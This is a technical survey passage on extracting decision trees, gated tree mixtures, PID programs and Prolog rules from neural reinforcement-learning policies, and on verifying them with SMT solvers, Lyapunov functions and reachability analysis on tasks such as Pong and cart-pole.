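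A tree with a linear function in each leaf is not limited to a fixed set of forces. For a version of cart-pole with a continuous force, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with one test and two leaves, each holding a formula that computes the force from the state. The tree earned the full return of 200, though its oracle was a controller from control theory instead of a neural network. Like a ReLU network, such a tree has one linear formula per region, but the tree already lists the regions. If the model of the system is also linear, the next state is a linear function of the current one within each region, so the checker can still work with linear inequalities.

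Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, allows a test to compare the difference between two variables with a threshold, as in "is the paddle's height minus the ball's height at most −0.59?" They add a column to the training data for each difference and let CART choose among all the columns. The inputs that reach a leaf then form a polyhedron that can have slanted sides, so a checker has to solve a small system of linear inequalities to see whether that polyhedron overlaps another set.

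On the Atari games, trees with one-variable tests performed far worse than the oracles, even with many nodes. This seems to conflict with VIPER's perfect Pong tree, which used only such tests. The inputs probably explain part of the difference. Bastani and colleagues gave their tree the ball's velocity, while Kohler and colleagues gave theirs current and previous positions, so a test on velocity would have needed two variables. A designer can supply this knowledge either by including velocity in the inputs or by allowing tests on the difference between two variables.

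The extra columns can take up too much memory. Seaquest's 172 variables require nearly 30,000 columns, and the extraction ran out of memory on the games with the most variables. Leaving out variables that never change reduced the 172 to 54, and the columns to about 3,000. This is safe only if those variables stay constant in use.

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, and 16 nodes were enough for Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. Tennis was too hard for a single 64-node tree. On simulated robots, the trees matched the oracle for the half-cheetah and a swimmer but failed to control a hopper and a two-legged walker. The half-cheetah result may depend on the oracle, since trees made with the same method in the later pruning study fell far short of that study's stronger oracle.

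### Trees that people can edit

INTERPRETER converts its trees into Python programs of nested if-else statements so that people can edit them. According to the manual for the game Seaquest, for example, the player should rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies. Both the network and the extracted program neglected the divers. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever a certain diver variable is positive. The share of runs in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

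A Pong program had a subtler flaw, in that one of its six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. This did no harm in normal play, where the two positions are 99.9 per cent correlated. In a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the correlation no longer holds and many policies play much worse. Using the ball's position in that one test prevented the drop without retraining. A reader could find the flaw in a few lines of code, although the average return on the original game would not have revealed it.

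An edit like the one for Seaquest also invalidates any earlier proof. The new rule comes before all the others and changes the action in a large part of the state space, so verification has to start again. Rechecking a program with a few dozen nodes should take little computation.

The evidence that people find these programs readable is thin. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, and INTERPRETER's came first on every measure. But the other three methods produced polynomial equations, long lists of rules and weighted logical formulas, so the study didn't make the obvious comparison with an ordinary decision tree.

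### MoËT: a linear gate over several trees

INTERPRETER's slanted tests can only compare two variables with equal weight. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, allow boundaries in any direction, but keep them out of the trees. Their model has several small "expert" trees and a *gate*, a simple formula that decides which tree to trust in each state. For a state x, the gate gives expert j the weight

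$$g_j(x) = \frac{\exp(\theta_j \cdot x)}{\sum_l \exp(\theta_l \cdot x)},$$

where θ_j is a list of learned numbers, one for each variable.

The gate should favour trees that do well in a region, while the trees should specialise in the regions that the gate gives them, so MoËT alternates between training the two. It first computes each tree's *responsibility* for each example, which is the gate's weight for that tree multiplied by the probability the tree gives to the oracle's action, rescaled so that the responsibilities for one example add up to 1. It then grows every tree with a modified Gini impurity that weights each example by the tree's responsibility for it. Finally, it adjusts the gate slightly towards the trees with high responsibility, and repeats these steps. This procedure replaces CART inside VIPER's loop.

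A small maze with one exit on the left and one on the right shows the advantage. The best policy goes left from every cell below the diagonal and right from the others. To copy this policy, VIPER needs 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid. MoËT needs 3 on a grid of any size, because the gate splits the grid along the diagonal and each expert is a single leaf. This example suits MoËT perfectly, but Vasic and colleagues also report higher rewards and fewer wrong actions than VIPER on five standard tasks, including cart-pole, Pong and lunar landing.

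In the original version of the model, every expert contributes to each decision according to its weight, so a checker would have to reason about exponential functions. Vasic and colleagues therefore made a second version, MoËTh, which follows only the expert with the largest weight. The exponential then no longer matters, because the largest weight always belongs to the largest θ_j · x. Expert j is in charge wherever

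$$(\theta_j - \theta_l)\cdot x \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other expert } l,$$

which is a set of linear inequalities. With E experts of L leaves each, the checker has at most E × L cases, whereas in a tree ensemble, where all the trees vote, it has to consider combinations of leaves. Vasic and colleagues translated a cart-pole policy of this kind into a formula for Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. They point out that a solver can also compare two policies, for example by finding an input on which they choose different actions.

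### Programs written in a small language

All the policies so far choose an action from the current state alone. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for programs that can also use earlier readings. The user supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that defines the program's allowed forms, and the algorithm fills in the details. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows if-then-else rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller computes its output from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

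The program it found for the accelerator reads only two of the car's 29 sensors. In words, it goes as follows:

- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, aim for an engine speed of 0.44; otherwise, aim for 0.40. (These are the simulator's units.)
- Set the accelerator to 3.97 times the gap between the target and the current engine speed, plus 0.01 times the sum of the last five gaps, plus 48.79 times the drop in engine speed since the previous reading.

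The search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search, first records a lap driven by a trained network. It lists program templates that fit the sketch, trying short ones first, and tunes their constants to match the network's output as closely as possible. As *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) points out, it then collects more data with DAGGER's loop. It looks for a better program among those with a similar structure and stops when the reward no longer improves. Like DAGGER, it gives critical states no extra weight.

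The programs could complete a lap but performed worse than the networks. The programs did, however, drive more smoothly, tolerate more sensor noise and adapt more easily to tracks not used in training. Bastani and colleagues were more critical, noting that networks outperformed such programs even on cart-pole.

The main novelty for a checker is that the program has memory. Its next action depends on the five latest engine speeds, so the state must include all five. Because the number of speeds is fixed, their sum takes five additions and the formula stays linear. A sum over the whole race would be harder to check because it could grow without limit.

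A program can also be a poor copy because its language can't express what the network does. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this with PROPEL, which repeats two steps instead of copying one finished network. It improves the policy by gradient steps in a larger space that includes neural networks, then uses imitation learning to find a nearby program and continues from there. This is a form of *mirror descent*, an optimisation method that alternates between improving a solution and projecting it back onto the permitted set. PROPEL's projection is only approximate, because nobody can search all programs, but the paper proves convergence results that allow for this. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) combines this kind of projection with DAGGER's growing dataset and a simpler search. On a pendulum swing-up task, it found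 short programs that performed almost as well as the network.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2019 method by Zhu and colleagues that searches, guided by counterexamples, for a program that is close to the network's policy and avoids unsafe states. This program serves as a *shield*, meaning the system switches between the program and the network, and the safety guarantee covers the combination.

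### Ordered rules in Prolog

A Prolog program consists of logical rules that can contain variables. One rule in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* is, in words, "move in direction D if the path to the key leads in direction D". This rule covers all four directions and any position of the key, while a tree that reads coordinates needs separate leaves for different arrangements.

The study builds its programs in three stages. It first records the network's preferred action in every reachable state, or uses DAGGER's loop if there are too many states. It then adds rules one by one, each with up to three conditions, and prefers rules that cover many of the remaining states and choose the right action in most of them. The program applies the first rule whose conditions hold, so the order of the rules matters. Finally, the study tries adding, reordering or deleting rules and keeps a change only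 if it increases the return.

The main test of all three stages was a small key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compute every return exactly. When the 15 networks had trained fully, copying alone produced six rules that earned the best possible return of 0.812 every time. When training had stopped early, the copies averaged only 0.603. The last stage raised the return of ten copies and left that of the other five unchanged. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 programs earned the best possible return, and the other earned 0.811. The final programs are excellent replacements for their networks, but they agreed with them on only about 71 per cent of the states visited, so a proof about a program establishes very little about its network.

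The advantage disappears on tasks without objects. A state in cart-pole or lunar landing is a list of measurements, so each rule combines thresholds on those measurements and describes a box. On cart-pole, the finest rules scored 479.6, compared with 489.8 for the networks, but they did not beat the CART and VIPER trees for any of the 15 networks. On lunar landing, they scored 155, compared with 221 for the networks. The study also proves that the number of rules needed to represent a diagonal boundary grows exponentially with the number of variables.

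The order of the rules makes extra work for a checker. The fifth rule, for example, applies only where the first four do not, and that region may be an irregular shape that the checker has to cut into several boxes.

### Readable and checkable are different things

VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes, which is too many for a person to keep in mind, though a computer can go through them in seconds. Kohler and colleagues similarly write that a person can always look up the tests behind one of VIPER's decisions but cannot work through a deep tree unaided.

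A large tree can still be readable one decision at a time. A tree with 15 levels may have thousands of leaves, but each decision involves at most 15 tests. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, extract a tree with DAGGER and give the path for a single state to a language model, which explains the decision in plain English. They tested this on simulated rescue robots, including in situations where the same move could serve two different strategies. For robots that put exploration first, explanations based on the path named the right strategy in 18 of 20 such cases, while explanations based on examples of the robots' behaviour never did. Because the path comes from the tree, it explains the network's decision only if both reach that decision for the same reasons.

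Short programs can be easy to read but hard to check. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) uses a small programming language for a robot in a grid world, with loops such as "while there is no marker here, move forward". Whether this loop ends depends on the map. If the robot reaches a wall before it finds a marker, it pushes against the wall forever. A checker can try every position on one small map. To prove something about all maps, it needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time round the loop, and no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

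The Prolog programs contain a loop of this kind that their rules don't show. Eight rules for the key-and-door puzzle fit on half a page and read like instructions to a person, but the complete program has 133 lines, including the routine that searches for the shortest path. The rules are short because that routine does the difficult computation. A proof must either cover the routine as well or assume it is correct.

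## Proving properties with a constraint solver

A constraint solver takes a list of conditions on unknown quantities and either finds values that meet them all or proves that no such values exist. To prove a property of a policy, engineers have the solver search for a violation, which gives them a counterexample if one exists and a proof if the solver establishes that none does. Bastani and colleagues checked four properties of their trees, two with the solver Z3 and two with related optimisation methods. The assumptions behind these results differ considerably.

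### From a tree to a formula

The example tree from the first section, which tests whether x is at most 3 and then whether v is at most 1, becomes a formula with one implication for each leaf:

$$(x \le 3 \Rightarrow a = \text{left}) \wedge (x > 3 \wedge v \le 1 \Rightarrow a = \text{left}) \wedge (x > 3 \wedge v > 1 \Rightarrow a = \text{right}).$$

Here a is the action, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Every state meets the condition of exactly one leaf, so the formula allows only the action that the tree would take.

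Take the specification "whenever x is at least 5 and v is at least 2, the action is right". It holds if the implication from the tree's formula to the specification is *valid*, meaning true for all values of x, v and a. Solvers work the other way round and look for a single set of values that makes a formula true. A formula with such a solution is *satisfiable*, and one without is *unsatisfiable*. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the link between the two: a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The engineer therefore gives the solver the tree's formula together with the negated specification,

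$$x \ge 5 \;\wedge\; v \ge 2 \;\wedge\; a = \text{left}.$$

Z3 is a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver. According to Katz and colleagues, one part of such a solver treats each inequality as simply true or false and looks for an assignment of these values that satisfies the formula's logical structure. Another part checks whether any real numbers are consistent with that assignment. For linear inequalities, this second part usually uses the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming.

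In the example, only the first and second leaves can give the action "left". The first would need x to be at most 3 and at least 5, and the second would need v to be at most 1 and at least 2. Both are impossible, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the specification holds. Each contradiction rules out a whole region of states, so a short computation can settle a claim about infinitely many of them. With the weaker condition that x is at least 2, the first leaf's constraints could be satisfied, and any solution the solver returned would be a counterexample.

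A claim about several steps also needs a model of the environment. Suppose that a push to the right adds 1 to the velocity, a push to the left subtracts 1, and the position changes by the current velocity. Using a subscript for the time step, the model is

$$(a_0 = \text{right} \Rightarrow v_1 = v_0 + 1) \wedge (a_0 = \text{left} \Rightarrow v_1 = v_0 - 1) \wedge (x_1 = x_0 + v_0).$$

For ten steps, the formula contains ten copies of the tree and ten of the model, which link the variables of each step to those of the next. A solution to this formula is a complete failing trajectory.

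A ReLU network can be written in the same way, with two implications for each unit, so its formula grows only in proportion to its size. But the ReLUs make the search for a counterexample hard. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that without them, the search would be a simple linear program. Checking one decision of a tree takes at most one linear program per leaf. Checking many steps is harder, because a tree with L leaves allows up to L^T sequences of leaves in T steps. The solver can avoid most of these sequences if it finds contradictions early, since a contradiction in the first three steps rules out every sequence that starts the same way.

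The kind of arithmetic in the model matters at least as much as the number of cases. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, deciding formulas with linear inequalities is NP-complete, but solvers handle large ones well in practice. With polynomial inequalities, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. With functions such as the cosine or the exponential, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every instance. The motion of a real pole on a cart involves sines and cosines, so the person building the model has to replace them with something simpler before a solver of this kind can help.

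### Toy Pong: a ball that always comes back

Bastani and colleagues obtained their strongest result on a toy version of Pong that is simple enough to model exactly. A ball bounces without friction off the sides and top of a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high. There is no opponent. The player moves a paddle along the bottom and loses if the ball lands 4 or more units from the paddle's centre. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The oracle, a network with 600 neurons, earned the maximum return of 250, averaged over 50 episodes. The extracted tree had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and also played perfectly in tests.

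The specification is that the player never loses, however long the game lasts. A finite number of copies of the tree cannot cover an endless game directly, so the proof uses an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and, whenever it holds, will hold again later. Here the condition is that the ball is in the upper half of the screen. If every ball that starts there returns there within a fixed number of steps, it will keep returning for as long as the game lasts. A lost ball could not return, so this proves that the player never loses.

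The number of steps can be fixed because Bastani and colleagues assume that the ball starts with a vertical speed of at least 1, and nothing in the game slows it down. The ball travels 40 units to fall the full height of the screen and rise again, so the trip takes at most 40 steps. Without a minimum speed, a ball moving almost horizontally could take arbitrarily long to return, and no finite formula would be long enough.

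The tree and the physics together divide the states into regions S₁ to S_k, and in each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. One step of the game is therefore

$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \left(s_{t-1} \in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = \beta_i^{\top} s_{t-1}\right),$$

where β_i holds the coefficients for region S_i. If ψ_t stands for "the ball is in the upper half at step t", the whole claim is

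$$\psi = \left(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \phi_t\right) \wedge \psi_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} \psi_t,$$

where ∨ means "or". The negation describes a trajectory of 40 steps that obeys the tree and the physics, starts in the upper half and never comes back.

The published paper joins the implications in φ_t with "or" instead of "and", an error that a NeurIPS 2018 reviewer noticed. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, and every state lies outside most of the regions, so the "or" version is always true and places no limits on how the ball moves. This mistake would cause false alarms rather than false proofs, because a ball that can jump anywhere can easily fail to return. Since Z3 eventually found the negation unsatisfiable, the error was probably only in the printed formula.

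With 16 leaves and 40 steps, there are up to 16^40, or about 10^48, sequences of leaves, even before counting the different ways the ball can bounce. Z3 still finished every check in under 5 seconds. It helped that the proof only has to consider balls that start on the way down, and that it can stop once the ball is moving up again, which shows that the paddle has hit it.

The first check produced the counterexample mentioned earlier. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate from side to side and miss it. The network did not have this flaw, and testing had not revealed it in the tree, which had a perfect average over its test episodes.

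Bastani and colleagues examined the failing trajectory by hand and found two ways to remove it. The tree was taking a clearly wrong action in one part of the state space, so the first fix adds a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. The second fix lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9 and leaves the tree unchanged. They reran the check with each fix, and Z3 proved both times that the player never loses. The second fix is less useful because it changes the game to suit the policy, and one NeurIPS reviewer asked why anybody would prefer it to changing the policy. Later work has automated the repair of trees from counterexamples.

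An independent reproduction of Bastani and colleagues' experiment confirmed that the method works when "and" replaces "or". Its code splits each step into a part for the paddle, which depends on the tree, and a part for the ball, which is written by hand from the rules of the game, so it doesn't need to work out the combined regions in advance. The complete check takes fewer than 300 lines of code, and Z3 took about 38 seconds on a laptop to check a tree considerably larger than the original.

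The paper does not give the paddle's speed, and the reproduction's first guess of 1 unit per step made some balls impossible for any controller to catch. If the ball and the paddle both start in the middle, the speed has to be at least 1.5. The formula in the paper appears to need a much higher speed, because it restricts only the ball and lets the paddle start anywhere. A ball at height 10 that falls at the maximum speed of 2 lands after five steps, and a paddle on the far side of the screen would have to move more than 5 units per step to reach it. Anyone relying on the proof would need to know what paddle speed it assumed.

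### Cart-pole: safe for ten steps

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues trained the network on a variant in which the cart has to travel to the right while keeping the pole up. They then tried to prove that the pole of the extracted policy never leans too far. If θ_t is the pole's angle from upright at step t and θ_max is the largest acceptable lean, the claim is

$$s_0 \in [-0.05, 0.05]^4 \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{\infty} |\theta_t| \le \theta_{\max}.$$

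Z3 can't check this directly, because the claim covers infinitely many steps and the equations of motion are not linear. Bastani and colleagues limited the claim to the first ten steps and replaced the equations with a linear approximation, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the push. Z3 proved this simplified claim in 1.5 seconds.

The check covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode, so it would pass a tree that lets the pole fall at step 50. A tree with two leaves, which is enough for a perfect return on this task, allows just 1,024 sequences of pushes in ten steps. König and colleagues have since verified much longer horizons by following sets of reachable states.

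The linear approximation also weakens the result, though this is easier to overlook. A simplified model can still support a real proof if it allows every motion that the true system can make, even if it also allows others. The solver may then report failures that would never happen, but if it finds none, the true system has none either. The cart-pole approximation instead predicts a single motion, which is close to the true one while the pole is nearly upright, and the proof doesn't bound the difference. Strictly, Z3 proved that a slightly different pole stays up. The difference is probably harmless over ten steps with small angles, but formal verification is supposed to remove that uncertainty. For future work, Bastani and colleagues suggest enclosing the true equations between linear upper and lower bounds.

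Researchers disagree about whether engineers can usually get a good enough model. Bastani and colleagues argue that models exist for most real robots, including sophisticated ones such as the walking robot ATLAS. One NeurIPS reviewer replied that a full model is typically not available in real-world domains, and another asked how hard it would be to write down the necessary constraints for standard simulated robots. The paper's own experiments partly support the reviewers. Bastani and colleagues report a return for the tree that controls the half-cheetah, the only simulated robot in the paper with many joints, but they prove nothing about that tree. For the original Atari Pong, they had no model and could not check whether the tree ever loses.

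### Stability: a different oracle

A pole that stays within 12 degrees of upright may still sway forever. *Stability* is the stronger requirement that the system settles down. The target state here is upright and at rest in the middle of the track. A policy is stable if there is a *region of attraction* around this state, meaning that the system approaches the target from every start state in the region.

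The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which plays the role of energy in a system with friction. It is a function W of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves. Suppose that a system with a single variable s changes at the rate ṡ = −s + s³, where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. With W(s) = s²,

$$\dot W = 2s\dot s = -2s^2(1 - s^2),$$

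which is negative whenever s lies strictly between −1 and 1 and is not zero. From any such start, W keeps shrinking and s approaches zero. From a start beyond 1, s grows without limit, so the guarantee is only local. The argument doesn't require anyone to compute a trajectory, and it has no horizon.

Finding a suitable W and the largest region where it works is a search problem. Bastani and colleagues solved it with *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which applies when the equations of motion are polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere, and a computer can search for such a form efficiently. They took W to be quadratic and fitted it to a linear approximation of the system. They then looked for the largest number ρ for which W falls everywhere in the region where W is below ρ. In general form, the condition is that some polynomial λ, which is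 never negative, satisfies

$$\lambda(s)\,\dot W(s) + \left(\rho - W(s)\right)\lVert s\rVert^2 \le 0 \quad \text{for all } s.$$

Where W is below ρ, the second term is positive except at the target, so the first term must be negative, which means W is falling. Where W is above ρ, the second term is negative and the condition is easy to meet. In the example, the two terms cancel exactly when λ = ½ and ρ = 1, which again gives the interval from −1 to 1.

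Bastani and colleagues first trained a network to balance the pole without moving to the right, and extracted a tree that also earned the full return of 200. Both policies kept the pole from falling, which was all the reward required, but neither was stable, so the tree had faithfully copied the network's fault. A controller that can only push left or right at full strength could hardly do better, because it can't apply zero force when the pole is balanced.

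They therefore replaced the oracle with an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a method from control theory that computes forces from a model of the system by repeatedly approximating that model with a linear one. It needs no neural network or training by trial and error, and it comes with a stability guarantee for the linear approximation. They used this oracle to extract the two-leaf tree with linear formulas described earlier.

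Only the leaf that contains the target matters for settling at the target, so Bastani and colleagues computed the region of attraction for that leaf's formula and kept the part inside the leaf region. But a trajectory that starts inside the leaf region can leave it on the way to the target, and then the other leaf's formula takes over, which the proof does not cover. The argument is sound if ρ is small enough that the whole region where W ≤ ρ lies inside the leaf region.

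The computation took 3.9 seconds. It approximated the equations of motion with a fifth-degree Taylor polynomial, which matches them very closely near the upright position, but again without a bound on the error. The resulting region contains every state in which all four variables lie between −0.03 and 0.03. Cart-pole's start states fill a wider box, and the box that Bastani and colleagues report covers only about 13 per cent of it by volume. The region extends beyond the reported box in some directions, but they do not show that it covers all the start states.

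They compared the result with a method that divides the state space into small cells and checks them one by one. In more than ten minutes, that method verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the one they had verified. They wrote that, to their knowledge, such enumeration was the only way to verify the stability of a neural network policy, but other methods now exist. The survey by Marzari and colleagues covers methods that verify Lyapunov functions which are themselves neural networks, though it adds that these methods shift the burden of verification instead of removing it.

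The stability result shows that a tree with linear leaves can be verified, but it provides little evidence about copying networks, because the network produced by reinforcement learning failed the requirement. The proof became possible only after the researchers replaced that network with a controller designed for stability. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* reports that some verification researchers consider writing a specification harder than checking it. Cart-pole is a fair example, since two policies with perfect returns lacked a property that a control engineer would have specified at the outset.

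### Robustness: how far a state can move before the action changes

The fourth property needs no model of the environment, because it concerns a single decision. A policy π is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it takes the same action in every state whose variables all lie within ε of those of s₀. If ε is larger than the sensor error, measurement noise can't change the decision. Bastani and colleagues studied this property mainly because they could check it for Atari Pong, for which they had no model.

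In the example tree, the action at x = 5 and v = 2 is "right". The action changes if the state moves into either of the two "left" regions. x has to fall by 2 to reach the region where x is at most 3, and v has to fall by 1 to reach the region where x is above 3 and v is at most 1. The nearest region is at distance 1, so ε = 1, and the action stays the same as long as x and v each change by less than 1.

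For a larger tree, the checker finds the distance from s₀ to each leaf ℓ with a different action by solving

$$\varepsilon(s_0; \ell) = \min_{s,\,\varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad s \in \text{region}(\ell), \quad |s_i - (s_0)_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every variable } i,$$

and then takes the smallest of these distances. (Bastani and colleagues print "max" in this formula. That can't be right, since any ε that meets the conditions could be made larger without limit.) Each distance is a small linear program.

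If every test concerns one variable, the linear programs are unnecessary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the distance from a state to a box directly. For each variable, they measure how far the state lies outside the box's interval, counting zero if it lies inside, and then take the largest of these gaps. The time needed grows linearly with the number of nodes, but only for a single tree. When many trees vote on the action, the same question is NP-complete, as *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) also points out, so an engineer who improves a policy by adding trees may lose the fast check.

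A policy can have a large ε and still choose the wrong action. For example, a policy that always pushes left is perfectly robust in every state. A small ε is not always a fault, because any policy that uses more than one action has to switch somewhere, and ε is close to zero near the switch. The example tree has an ε of only 0.1 at x = 3.1 and v = 2. The measure also gives the same weight to a change of 1 in position and a change of 1 in velocity, although sensors may measure one far more accurately than the other.

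Bastani and colleagues computed ε for the 769-node Pong tree at five randomly chosen states and got values from 0.5 to 2.8. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds. For the perfect-scoring tree extracted with DAGGER, which has about ten times as many nodes, each took 36 to 40 seconds. The direct method could be much faster, since it needs only a few thousand comparisons for the 769-node tree.

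Reluplex, the network verifier by Katz and colleagues, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds to check a neural network at four of the same five states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Checking the tree was therefore about 4 times faster at the network's fastest state and more than 1,200 times faster at its slowest. Reluplex answers yes or no for a given ε, so each state required four runs to narrow the answer to within 0.1, whereas the answers for the tree were accurate to within 0.00001.

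This is the paper's only direct measurement of how much easier a tree is to check than a network, and it covers just five states, too few for a reliable average when the times vary so widely. The tree's oracle reads screen images, so Bastani and colleagues compared the tree with a separate network, which they trained with a different algorithm on the short list of numbers that the tree reads. They do not report the network's ε values, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the tree or the network was more robust. Reluplex was also a first-generation tool, and network verifiers have improved considerably since 2018.

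## Following all reachable states over many steps

Z3's cart-pole proof covered ten steps, and the solver had to treat them as one large formula. Reachability analysis instead goes through an episode step by step and keeps track of every state the system could be in. From the set of start states S₀, it computes

$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s,\pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \,\},$$

where f is the model that gives the next state for each state and action. Each of these sets is a *reachable set*. If none of the sets from S₀ to Sₙ overlaps the unsafe states, the policy is safe for n steps.

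All the states in a leaf region share an action, so a computer can move them together, even if there are infinitely many. At each step, it cuts the current set of states along the boundaries of the leaf regions and moves each piece according to its action. It then discards pieces that others already cover and checks the rest against the specification.

### One step on the example tree

The example tree goes right if x is above 3 and v is above 1, and otherwise goes left. In the earlier model, the new position is x + v, and v falls by 1 after "left" and rises by 1 after "right". Suppose the system can start anywhere with x between 2 and 4 and v between 0 and 2. The tree's boundaries cut this box into three pieces:

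| Piece | Action | Box after one step |
|---|---|---|
| x from 2 to 3, v from 0 to 2 | left | x from 2 to 5, v from −1 to 1 |
| x from 3 to 4, v from 0 to 1 | left | x from 3 to 5, v from −1 to 0 |
| x from 3 to 4, v from 1 to 2 | right | x from 4 to 6, v from 2 to 3 |

The second new box lies inside the first, and both come from the action "left", so the checker can drop the second. This leaves two boxes for the next step.

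The first new box contains the state x = 5, v = −1, which the system can't reach. If v is −1 after the step, it was 0 before, so the position did not change and is still at most 4. The box includes this state because the checker computes the range of each variable separately, which loses the link between a high velocity and a large change in position. The states reachable from the first piece form a slanted parallelogram with a third of the box's area. Using a set larger than the true one is called *over-approximation*.

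A "safe" verdict is still a proof, because the enlarged sets contain the true ones, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. Suppose a state is unsafe when x > 4.5 and v < −0.75. The first new box overlaps that region, so the checker raises an alarm, even though no start state leads there. Cutting the start box into four strips, each half a unit high in v, and checking them separately removes this false alarm but creates more pieces to follow.

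The main difficulty is the number of pieces, which can grow as fast as the number of leaf sequences that Z3 had to deal with. Most pieces overlap only a few leaf regions, and the total usually stays far below this limit. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) write in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that, in their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often the reachable states straddle a boundary where the action changes.

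They also proved that no algorithm can remove the difficulty altogether. Even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the variables, deciding whether a tree policy reaches its goal within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, such as checking a property of a ReLU network. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, because a tree in a loop can act as a computer. Two variables can hold counters and a third the current line of a program, while the tree's tests look up what that line does. A tree is therefore easy to check for one decision, but in the worst case it loses this advantage over long runs.

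### Boxes and zonotopes

Boxes fit the tree exactly, because cutting a box at a threshold gives two smaller boxes. The error comes from the movement. A *zonotope* has the opposite strength. It consists of all points

$$c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le \xi_j \le 1,$$

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₘ, called generators, give the directions in which the set extends. The first piece of the example has its centre at (2.5, 1) and the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). After the step, the centre is (3.5, 0) and the generators are (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), which describe exactly the slanted parallelogram. An affine step, meaning a linear one plus a constant, always turns a zonotope into another zonotope without error, so the impossible state (5, −1) never appears.

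The error returns at the next cut. The line x = 3 divides the parallelogram, leaving a triangle on its left. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so none can match the triangle exactly, and the checker has to enclose it in a larger one. Whether zonotopes or boxes work better depends on whether the movement or the cutting adds more error. König and colleagues use zonotopes for the mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, because its position and velocity depend strongly on each other. They use boxes for cart-pole, where the policies switch actions often and cut the sets many times.

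### What happens between two decisions

The methods described so far check the system's state only at the moments when the policy makes a decision. A drone could leave its safe corridor after one decision and return before the next, and these methods would miss it. Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies a tree policy in continuous time, where differential equations describe the motion.

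Their algorithm encloses the motion in *Taylor models*. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error, so it can follow a curved path closely without losing the guarantee. For each period between decisions, the algorithm computes one set that contains every state during the period and another that contains the states at the end. It checks the first set against the specification and passes the second down the tree. If the whole second set falls on one side of a test, the algorithm follows that branch. Otherwise it puts a box around the set and cuts the box in two. It can skip the cut when all the leaves the set could reach have the same action. This reduces the error, most of which comes from replacing curved sets with boxes.

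In the largest test, a quadrotor has to follow a corridor for 30 decisions. Schilling and colleagues trained a 177-node tree on 500 state-action pairs from a neural network, and their tool verified it for the full set of start states. The paper gives the time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Other researchers had already verified the original network, but they had to split the start states into 16 parts, each taking 10 to 59 minutes. The tree took less time to verify, though the two groups used different tools.

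Trees can also make reachable states harder to follow, because a tree can choose opposite actions on the two sides of a threshold and so split one set of states into two that move apart. A network with a continuous output usually gives similar actions in similar states, so a small set tends to stay together. According to Schilling and colleagues, neither tools for networks nor a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches could handle this splitting. On cart-pole, the general tool got through four decisions but got stuck at the fifth, the first one where it had to split a set.

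Their own algorithm proved that a cart-pole tree with three leaves keeps the pole's angle within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, forever. The tree pushes left if the pole leans or turns far enough to the left, and otherwise pushes right. The proof needs only finitely many steps because the analysis reaches a *fixpoint*, where the newest sets lie entirely inside sets already explored, so further steps add no new states. The explored sets form an invariant like the one in the toy Pong proof. Bastani and colleagues had suggested looking for such an invariant in cart-pole.

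The fixpoint covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The tree doesn't use the cart's position, and the position doesn't affect the pole, so the proof is sound for the pole. It doesn't show whether the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre, as the standard task requires. The tool also failed in a first attempt at a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down.

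### How far the cart-pole proofs now reach

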